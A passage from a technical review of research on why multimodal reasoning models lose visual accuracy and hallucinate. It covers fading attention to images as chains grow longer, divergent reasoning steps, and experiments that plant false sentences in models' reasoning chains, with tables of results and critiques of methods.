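A fairer test changes the length of the chain within one model. Liu and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They limited the number of tokens in the chain.
- They interrupted the chain and added the word "Wait", which makes the model continue.
- They changed the model's internal state. At each layer, they subtracted its average state during short chains from its average state during long ones, which gave a direction d, and then set new state = state + αd. A positive α makes the chain longer and a negative one makes it shorter.

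With all three methods, accuracy usually rose at first as the reasoning chains got longer, then fell. It peaked at longer chains for mathematical problems than for questions about what a picture shows. The published curves cover chains of up to 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception tasks, which is short by current standards.

Giving the models an empty reasoning chain lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. If long chains were the whole problem, removing the reasoning should have improved perception. The models may do badly because the format is unfamiliar, but the result also fits the extra training having caused some of the decline in perception.

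### One score for two abilities

Since reasoning and perception peak at different lengths, Liu and colleagues combine them in a measure called RH-AUC. They test a model at several chain lengths on 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. They rescale the reasoning accuracies R and the perception accuracies H to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by R and calculate the area under the curve:

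RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁)/2

Suppose a model gets 40%, 47% and 50% of the reasoning questions right with a short, a medium and a long chain, and 58%, 60% and 55% of the perception questions (invented figures). After rescaling, the reasoning scores R are 0, 0.7 and 1, and the perception scores H are 0.6, 1 and 0. The area under the curve of H against R is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Here are the results for seven of the models. The chain length is the average on perception questions.

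| Model | Fine-tuned on reasoning first | Chain length | Perception | Reasoning | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | No | 131 | 52.8% | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | No | 90 | 62.3% | 51.8% | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | No | 110 | 63.3% | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | No | 140 | 62.0% | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | No | 140 | 60.3% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Yes | 163 | 55.7% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
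| OpenVLThinker-7B | Yes | 188 | 59.2% | 48.9% | 0.54 |

Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the two with the longest reasoning chains had the lowest perception accuracy. Only those two had the additional fine-tuning, so the table does not show how much either factor contributed to the lower accuracy.

RH-AUC can mislead when used to rank models. Ocean-R1-3B scores slightly higher than ThinkLite-VL-7B although it is about 10 points worse at perception and 5 points worse at reasoning. This is probably because of the rescaling. If the researchers rescale each model's scores separately, lowering a model's perception score by 30 points at every length would not change its RH-AUC. RH-AUC would then describe the shape of the trade-off but not how often the model is wrong.

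### How attention shifts from image to text

The proposed mechanism starts with attention, in which the model gives every earlier token a weight when it generates a new one. As *SAGE* (2026) points out, these weights must add up to 1, so more weight on text tokens leaves less for image tokens.

As in long image descriptions, the text grows while the number of image tokens stays the same. If a prompt had 256 image tokens and 50 text tokens, and all tokens had equal weight, the image would get 84% of the attention at the start, 42% after 300 tokens of reasoning and 20% after 1,000. Real weights are far from equal, but measurements show the same trend. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text keeps growing.

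As the image loses influence, the model's predictions move towards its language prior. Any wrong word it generates then becomes context for the words that follow. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's predictions with and without the image. They found that the image had less effect on the predictions as the text grew longer, and that hallucinations tended to occur in clusters.

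Declining attention to the image is not necessarily a fault, because a model that has written that the bar for 2019 stands at 40 can do the arithmetic without using the chart again. High attention does not guarantee a right answer. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wrongly answered yes, and its attention to the picture was highest at the layer that produced the answer. This is a single example from a model that does not write reasoning chains, but it shows that the amount of attention can be a poor guide to errors.

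The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an intervention in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which inserted either the picture again at four points in the reasoning chain or a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both immediately raised attention to the image and reduced the late decline in accuracy. Repeating the picture worked better, with accuracy about 1.5% above ordinary reasoning. The inserted sentence helped even though it made the chain longer, so length alone cannot be the cause of the decline.

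Tian and colleagues also stopped reasoning chains early and asked for an immediate answer. On two benchmarks with detailed images, accuracy fell by more than 2% between its peak and the end of the chain, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning. When Vision-R1 completed the full chain, 55% of its errors were perception errors and 33% were logic errors. In about a third of the perception errors, the model had given the right answer at an earlier stopping point. That share is probably too high, because one correct answer at any of several stops counted, and the model could have guessed it.

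Developers can also train models directly to keep attending to the image. *Remember-R1* (2026) describes rewards for doing so late in the reasoning chain, which slow the decline in attention.

### Divergent thinking

Attention to the image also fades in models that write no reasoning chain. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (March 2026), Ma, Suo and colleagues (not the ViSiP-Bench team) therefore looked for a cause specific to chains. They blame "divergent thinking", steps where the model reasons by association instead of from the visual evidence. To give an invented example, a model might identify candles, infer a birthday and then mention a cake.

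They divided reasoning chains from R1-Onevision into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as divergent or normal, and three people checked the labels. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the divergent segments as in the normal ones. The labels may exaggerate this difference, because a sentence about a cake looks more like free association when the picture contains no cake. A segment could therefore be labelled divergent partly because it contains a hallucination.

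To locate such passages automatically, they calculate a score called visual entropy. They convert the model's final internal state at each of the m image tokens into word probabilities, and look up the probability pᵢ of the word the model is about to write:

E = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln m

They describe E as running from 0 to 1, which requires the pᵢ to add up to 1. With 256 image tokens, E is ln 4 / ln 256 = 0.25 for a word that four tokens support equally, 0.5 for 16 tokens, and 1 for all 256. The method treats a step as divergent when E is above 0.5.

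In those steps, it multiplies the probability of each candidate word by e^(−αE), with α set to 0.75. In an invented example, "fork" has a probability of 0.50 and an E of 1, while "spoon" has a probability of 0.35 and an E of 0.25. The penalty reduces the probabilities to 0.24 and 0.29, so the model writes "spoon". The penalty can change the odds between two words by a factor of at most 2.1, so it cannot reverse a strong preference. It could also count against a correct word such as "sky", because the evidence for the sky is spread over much of the picture.

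The table shows results for PixelReasoner-7B, with VCD (visual contrastive decoding) for comparison. PAI is an existing method that strengthens attention to the image. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with pictures.

| Method | Where applied | Captions with an absent object | Correct on MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| VCD | Whole output | 19.8% | 61.9% |
| PAI | Divergent steps | 19.6% | 63.2% |
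| Visual entropy | Normal steps | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Visual entropy | All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |
| Visual entropy | Divergent steps | 15.4% | 64.0% |

Most of the reduction in mentions of absent objects comes from the divergent steps. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the method defines normal steps as those where the chosen word has a low E, and a low E means almost no penalty. The gain on MathVista also depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the score rose only from 63.1% to 63.6%.

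### Correcting the chain

In *Seeing Through the Chain* (February 2026), Fang, Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models pay less attention to the image than the original model does. They then checked the reasoning chain and the final answer separately for objects that were not in the image. Most answers mentioned such an object when the chain had, but almost none did when the chain had not. Some answers contained no errors even though the chain did, so models sometimes recover from an early mistake.

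Ma and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.96 between the hallucination rates of reasoning chains and answers. This correlation doesn't prove that errors spread from one to the other, because a difficult image could cause errors in both.

Fang and colleagues' remedy, C3PO, first shortens the model's own reasoning chains by deleting the 10% of tokens that a scoring program ranks as least important, such as function words, and fine-tunes the model on the shortened chains. The second stage is preference training, similar to the method used on radiology reports. It trains the model to prefer a chain corrected by a stronger model over the uncorrected chain, a chain written with part of the picture masked, and a chain written under instructions to rely on language priors.

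They measured how many descriptions of 300 photographs mentioned an absent object:

| Model | Before training | Shortened chains only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% |

Both stages together improved every model, but only by 5 to 16 descriptions out of 300. Shortening alone made R1-Onevision worse. Deleting a tenth of the tokens is a weak test of whether length matters.

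Fang and colleagues also offer a proof that shortening helps. It uses the quantity

L = I(X; Z) − λ I(Y; Z)

where I measures shared information, X is the input, Y the correct answer and Z the chain, and a lower L is better. The proof assumes that the deleted tokens carry no further information about the correct answer. Deleting them then leaves the second term unchanged and can only reduce the first. The proof cannot show that the scoring program picks such tokens, or that a lower L means fewer hallucinations.

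### Added objects or missed ones

If language priors caused the decline in perception, reasoning models should more often report objects that are likely but absent. Results on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, do not clearly show this. Fang and colleagues' scores imply that, on adversarial questions before C3PO, their five models wrongly answered "yes" for 2% to 8% of the absent objects but missed 28% to 32% of the objects present. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in the separate study described earlier, were 5% and 22%.

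The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different prompts, but it suggests that the reasoning models lose accuracy mainly by overlooking things or being too cautious, neither of which is over-generalisation from text. C3PO reduced the share of missed objects to about 25–27%, while wrong "yes" answers became slightly more common in all five models.

### Telling the explanations apart

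If fading attention is the main cause, errors should become more likely as more text comes before a sentence, whatever that text contains. If divergent thinking is the main cause, the risk should depend on the kind of step, even early in a chain. Researchers could test this by comparing divergent and normal steps at the same position, or by lengthening a chain with neutral text that involves no associations. More errors after neutral text would support the attention explanation.

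The two could also be parts of one process. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that attention to the image is especially weak at transitions where the model is uncertain how to continue. These may often be the steps that Ma and colleagues call divergent. In their table, strengthening attention at those steps helped, but less than the entropy penalty did. The next section describes an experiment with planted statements that tests the attention explanation more directly.

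### Extra reasoning in newer models

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. *Humanity's First Exam* tested much stronger models, and visual perception accounted for 73% of their wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models at a low and a high reasoning setting. The table shows the share of question groups in which a model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

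| Model | Vision, low | Vision, high | Mathematics and symbols, low | Mathematics and symbols, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 83.7% | 90.2% | 57.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 81.8% | 77.3% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 66.8% | 69.9% | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58.3% | 62.4% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 62.1% | 47.9% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.9% | 55.7% | 43.9% | 85.3% |
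| Average of all 18 | 50.1% | 53.9% | 57.4% | 80.5% |

More reasoning added 23 points on mathematics and symbols but only 4 on vision. The vision score rose in ten models and fell in eight. Seven of the eight falls were under 5 points, which is at most about two of the 51 groups, so they could be due to chance. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's fall of 14 points is harder to attribute to chance. Across the whole test, this model wrote an average of 13,775 tokens of reasoning per answer on the high setting and 601 on the low one.

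Some reasoning helps with pictures. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with reasoning switched off, 30.5% on the low setting and 29.2% on the high one. Liu and colleagues found similar curves, with moderate reasoning chains doing better than very short or very long ones. More reasoning added an average of 13 points on questions about how objects are arranged in space, which Kelly and colleagues treat as a separate category from vision, and 2 points on counting objects.

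Few of the remaining errors look like learned habits. Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% to miscounting. More than half of the counting errors were near misses. A model solved the familiar version of an altered question or accepted a false premise in only 8% of wrong answers. Longer chains may help so little with counting partly because the image encoder never captured the necessary detail, and more text cannot supply it.

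## False statements in a model's own reasoning

GPT-4 once answered that 9677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. Asked separately, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call this snowballing, because the model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to support it. (This team, led by Muru Zhang, is neither of the Zhang teams cited earlier.)

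"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and an early ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No" and only then gave reasons. Many of these answers were wrong and came with invented facts. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. These figures may be too high, since a model that always answered "no" would appear to detect every false claim.

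Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, extended the test to images. They put a false description of a picture into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model about the false detail. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 71% to 15%. When the researchers asked for a short answer, every open model lost at least 31 points of accuracy, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, lost only 8.

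In both studies, the false statement was part of an answer. A model that writes a reasoning chain first has a chance to catch the error before it answers.

### One planted sentence

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models check their own reasoning against the picture. They wrote one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning chain and let the model continue. The picture stayed in the input, so the model could have checked the sentence at any point.

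The test has 3,000 items, 1,000 each from photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images of a printed page. One photograph shows a skateboarder with short hair, and the question is "How long is the hair?" Each model answered once with nothing planted and once after each of these openings:

- A neutral sentence, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."
- A true sentence, which gives the boy's hair as short.
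- A false sentence, "The boy's hair is long."

After the false sentence, the open model InternVL3.5-8B wrote "Final answer: long" without further reasoning. The researchers then replaced the photograph with a written description that began "A short-haired blond skateboarder" and inserted the same false sentence. This time the model wrote "Wait", pointed out that the evidence mentions short hair, and answered "short".

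An item counts for a model only if the model gets it right both with nothing planted and after the true sentence. On these items, Lyu and colleagues calculate

recovery rate = right answers after the false sentence / all counted items

adoption rate = answers that follow the false sentence / all counted items

The rest are other wrong answers and chains that ran out of space. On photographs, the ten models averaged 94% correct after the neutral sentence. Part of the 6% they got wrong is probably chance, because the researchers selected items that a model had already answered correctly once and asked again. The recovery rate should therefore be compared with 94%, not 100%.

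### How often models recover

The last column of the table shows recovery when a description replaces the photograph, on items that the model can solve in both forms.

| Model | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics | Description instead of photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.7% | 80.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.0% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 52.0% |
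| GLM-4.1V-9B | 57.8% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 92.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.2% | 87.7% | 69.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.0% | 56.6% | 67.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 57.4% | 84.5% | 95.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 61.6% | 88.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16.2% | 38.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Average | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% | 85.7% |

On photographs, the models recovered from a planted false statement half the time and adopted the false answer 46% of the time. Unclear pictures do not explain this, because average recovery was still only 47.5% on photographs where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99 without the planted statement.

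Lyu and colleagues suggest that models recover more easily from false statements about charts and mathematics because a false number leads to an unusual result and contradicts a printed one, whereas long hair is as plausible as short hair. Models also recovered more often when they could read the disputed value directly from a chart (74%) than when they had to calculate with it (68%).

### Checking against text

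Nine of the ten models recovered more often when given a description instead of a photograph, and the average gain across all ten was 36 points. For charts and mathematics, supplying the data table or the problem as text added only about 9 points. The mathematics images already contain printed text, so the models seem to have less trouble with using an image at all than with checking a sentence against something that is not written down.

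The descriptions also make the task easier because they can put the contradiction into words. "Short-haired" contradicts "the boy's hair is long" almost word for word, but a photograph contains no such phrase. The people who wrote the descriptions had not seen the questions, and 110 of the 500 descriptions that the researchers audited lacked the necessary fact, so the researchers added a sentence stating it. The average advantage of text was 49 points with these 110 descriptions and 31 with the other 390. The lower figure is probably the better estimate.

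Qwen3.6-35B is the exception, scoring 7 points higher on photographs and 9 points higher on charts with the image than with the description. On the skateboarder item, it located the boy's head in the photograph, examined the hair and recovered from its false statement. When given the description, it stopped reasoning right after the false statement and answered "long".

### The effect of size

Lyu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5. The recovery rate on photographs was 14% with 2 billion parameters, 37% with both 4 billion and 9 billion, and 50% with 35 billion. With descriptions, the 4-billion-parameter model already recovered 89% of the time.

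The last step changes more than size, because the 35-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while the smaller ones use all of theirs. Six of the ten models in the main test use only some of their parameters for each token. Size also matters less than other differences between model families, since Gemma, with 26 billion parameters, recovers 84% of the time and ERNIE, with 28 billion, recovers 16% of the time.

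No model in the experiment has more than 35 billion parameters. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on models with up to 235 billion in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*. They let a model reason about one picture, swapped the picture for a very similar one with a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and let the model continue. The earlier reasoning then works like a long series of planted statements, because it describes a picture that is no longer in the input.

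The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL got 88.8% of the new pictures right when shown only those, but 34.1% after a swap. That is a loss of 55 percentage points, compared with 39 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Larger size evidently did not help here, although a whole chain of wrong details is a harder test than one sentence. Shi and colleagues left out closed commercial models because these do not allow the necessary changes, so the strongest models of late 2026 remain untested.

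### Wording and placement

Models followed the false sentence more often when it was written in the first person and began "Looking at the image". On half of the items, average recovery fell from 46% to 34% on photographs, from 73% to 64% on charts and from 80% to 56% on mathematics. One problem asks for x in 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the false sentence gives the exponent on the left as 10. MiMo-VL-7B used the printed 8 and answered 4 when it was given the plain version, but used 10 and answered 5 when it was given the first-person version.

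Lyu and colleagues also moved the plain false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message. Kimi's recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% and ERNIE's from 15% to 62%, but Gemma's fell from 84% to 37%. So a model that readily accepts a false sentence in its own reasoning may reject it from a user, and vice versa. A general tendency to accept any text in the input would not produce this pattern.

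### Whether the models stop looking

The research in the previous section suggests that long chains draw attention away from the image, and a planted false sentence might do the same. Lyu and colleagues measured four models' attention to the image over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence. For each model and each kind of item, they compared chains that led to the right answer with chains that led to the false one. Nine of the twelve comparisons showed no clear difference. In the other three, attention to the image was 30% to 36% higher in the chains that led to the right answer.

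They also checked where in the photograph two of the models directed their attention. When MiMo adopted the false answer, its attention was 3.9 times as dense on the object as on the rest of the picture, about the same as when it recovered (3.8 times). InternVL's attention was only 1.5 times as dense on the object when it adopted the false answer, compared with 3.1 times when it recovered, so weaker attention to the object may have contributed to its errors.

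Chains that ended in the false answer rarely contained an objection to the false sentence. Two other language models labelled a sample of 3,000 chains. One labelled 2.4% of the chains with false answers as noting a conflict, and the other labelled 7.3%. An explicit objection isn't necessary for recovery, since in more than half of the successful cases the model used the right fact without mentioning the false sentence.

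Shi and colleagues instead blame insufficient attention to the image. When a user sent a new message telling the 235-billion-parameter model to check the image again, accuracy after a swap rose from 34.1% to 85.4%. Such messages also raised attention to the image much more than the model's own "let me check" did. But a new message may change other things, such as whether the model treats its earlier reasoning as settled, and attention could rise as a side effect.

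Lyu and colleagues looked only at the start of a chain, where attention has had little time to fade, while Shi and colleagues looked at the end. Lost attention does not explain why models adopt an early false sentence, but it could make late errors harder to correct.

### Three remedies

The first remedy, based on the attention explanation, doubles the weight that the model gives to image tokens. The second adds the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted one. The third fine-tunes models on chains in which a model checks a false sentence against the image and recovers. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on chains that covered the same items but began with a true sentence.

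The table combines all three kinds of item and covers the two models that received every remedy. The figures for the added sentence are calculated from published percentages for each kind.

| Remedy | InternVL, recovery | MiMo, recovery | InternVL, right after a true sentence | MiMo, right after a true sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Double attention to the image | 58.4% | 70.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
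| Added sentence | 75.1% | 73.7% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuning, control | 69.6% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 88.4% | 85.2% | 96.2% | 93.5% |

Doubling attention made almost no difference, which is further evidence that lost attention is not the cause. A more selective method of strengthening attention lowered recovery by 2.5 points in one case and raised it by 4.7 points in another.

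The added sentence raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points in all ten models, but it sometimes did harm on the other items. Qwen3.6-35B's recovery on charts fell by 14.5 points, and after a true sentence it got only 79.6% of the charts right. Lyu and colleagues call this over-correction, but in their example the model confirmed that the true sentence matched the chart and then answered "True" instead of calculating the difference the question asked for.

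The first row is 100% by definition, because the researchers kept only items that the model had answered correctly after a true sentence. This also makes the other rows look worse than they are, since accuracy would drop a few points on any second attempt, as it did after the neutral sentence.

Fine-tuning on recoveries worked best. It also raised recovery on the first-person version, which the training data did not include, from 44% to 87% for InternVL and from 55% to 83% for MiMo. The fine-tuned models still did well when the opening sentence was true, so they evidently did not just learn to reject it.

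The comparison with the control overstates MiMo's gain, because 230 of its 750 answers ran out of space after the control training, compared with 96 after fine-tuning on recoveries. Among finished answers to all items, MiMo got 75% right after the control training and 89% after the recovery training. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned models on errors later in a chain or on the models' own errors.

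### Conflicts that nobody planted

The 50% recovery rate was measured after planting false sentences, so it doesn't show how often models reason incorrectly in ordinary use. With nothing planted, models answered about 82% of the photograph questions correctly, so most of what they would write about these pictures is probably true. Planted sentences can also differ from the mistakes models make themselves.

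Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, studied contradictions that arise without intervention. In one reasoning chain, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly wrote that a beach sign points left, then wrote that all the signs point right and based its answer on the second statement. Across four models and four benchmarks, 42% of the chains contained such a contradiction. Looking again did not make the models more accurate. From one look to the next, observations changed from right to wrong 4.2% of the time and from wrong to right 4.0% of the time.

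One experiment tested whether a model follows a correct or an incorrect observation by taking one of each from the same reasoning chain, adding both to the end of that chain and letting the model answer.

| Added to the end of the chain | Right answers | With a notice that the two conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Right observation, then wrong | 20.9% | 66.6% |
| Wrong observation, then right | 82.8% | 81.8% |
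| Right observation, then an unrelated one | 89.4% | Not tested |
| Wrong observation, then an unrelated one | 13.9% | Not tested |

The last two rows show that models can use the earlier observation when nothing contradicts it. When a later observation does contradict it, they mostly follow the later one. A false sentence planted at the start may have so much influence because the model often writes no observation after it that contradicts it.

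The notice identifies the object and property in dispute but not which observation is right. Ma and colleagues turned it into a remedy called PINC, in which two small text-only models search a finished chain for contradictions and add the notice when they find one. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points on questions whose original chains had contradictions and by 4.1 points overall. Adding a general reminder to check for conflicting observations to every chain raised overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. PINC could not have helped InternVL with the skateboarder, because nothing in that chain contradicted the false statement.

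### A habit of consistency

These errors can be interpreted as over-generalisation, although Lyu and colleagues do not describe them that way. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that snowballing happens because training teaches models to continue a text consistently with what comes before. In most text, the sentences after "The boy's hair is long" are consistent with it. Following that pattern is usually right, but the model applies it too broadly when it continues from that sentence even though the picture shows it is false.

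The best support comes from text alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without reasoning training the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in their own reply. He measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an earlier error is its own rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The measured average was 64.5%. Typical fine-tuning examples for such models contained no words of correction such as "Wait" or "However", while examples from two large collections of reasoning chains typically contained 30 to 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%,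 and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%.

Tsui changed the training examples and found fewer errors, as did Lyu and colleagues. This is expected if models learn the habit from consistent text. The evidence is weaker than that from planted correlations, because neither team trained a model on consistent text to create the habit and then measured the errors it caused.

Models do not always build on false statements in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) planted wrong steps and false mathematical facts in the chains of nine text-only reasoning models, which nearly always recovered. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. When the researchers reworded a chain to contain fewer such expressions, accuracy fell, even though the content was the same. Interventions near the start did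 the most damage, and Lyu and colleagues planted their sentence at the very start. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) reports that, with images, models instead mostly carried planted errors forward.

Reasoning models may have learned to check their arithmetic but not their descriptions of images. This is perhaps because the reasoning chains they were trained on contain many corrections to arithmetic and few to image descriptions, though nobody has counted them.

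The results with conflicting observations also fit the consistency account poorly. A model that tried to agree with everything it had written would have to deal with the contradiction, but these models usually follow the latest statement. They may instead rely on a different regularity, that what they have just written about a picture is usually right. If so, they should trust planted statements most on the kinds of item they read most accurately. The averages show the opposite, with recovery highest on mathematics, where accuracy with nothing planted was 95%, and lowest on photographs, where it was 82%. But the three kinds of item differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.
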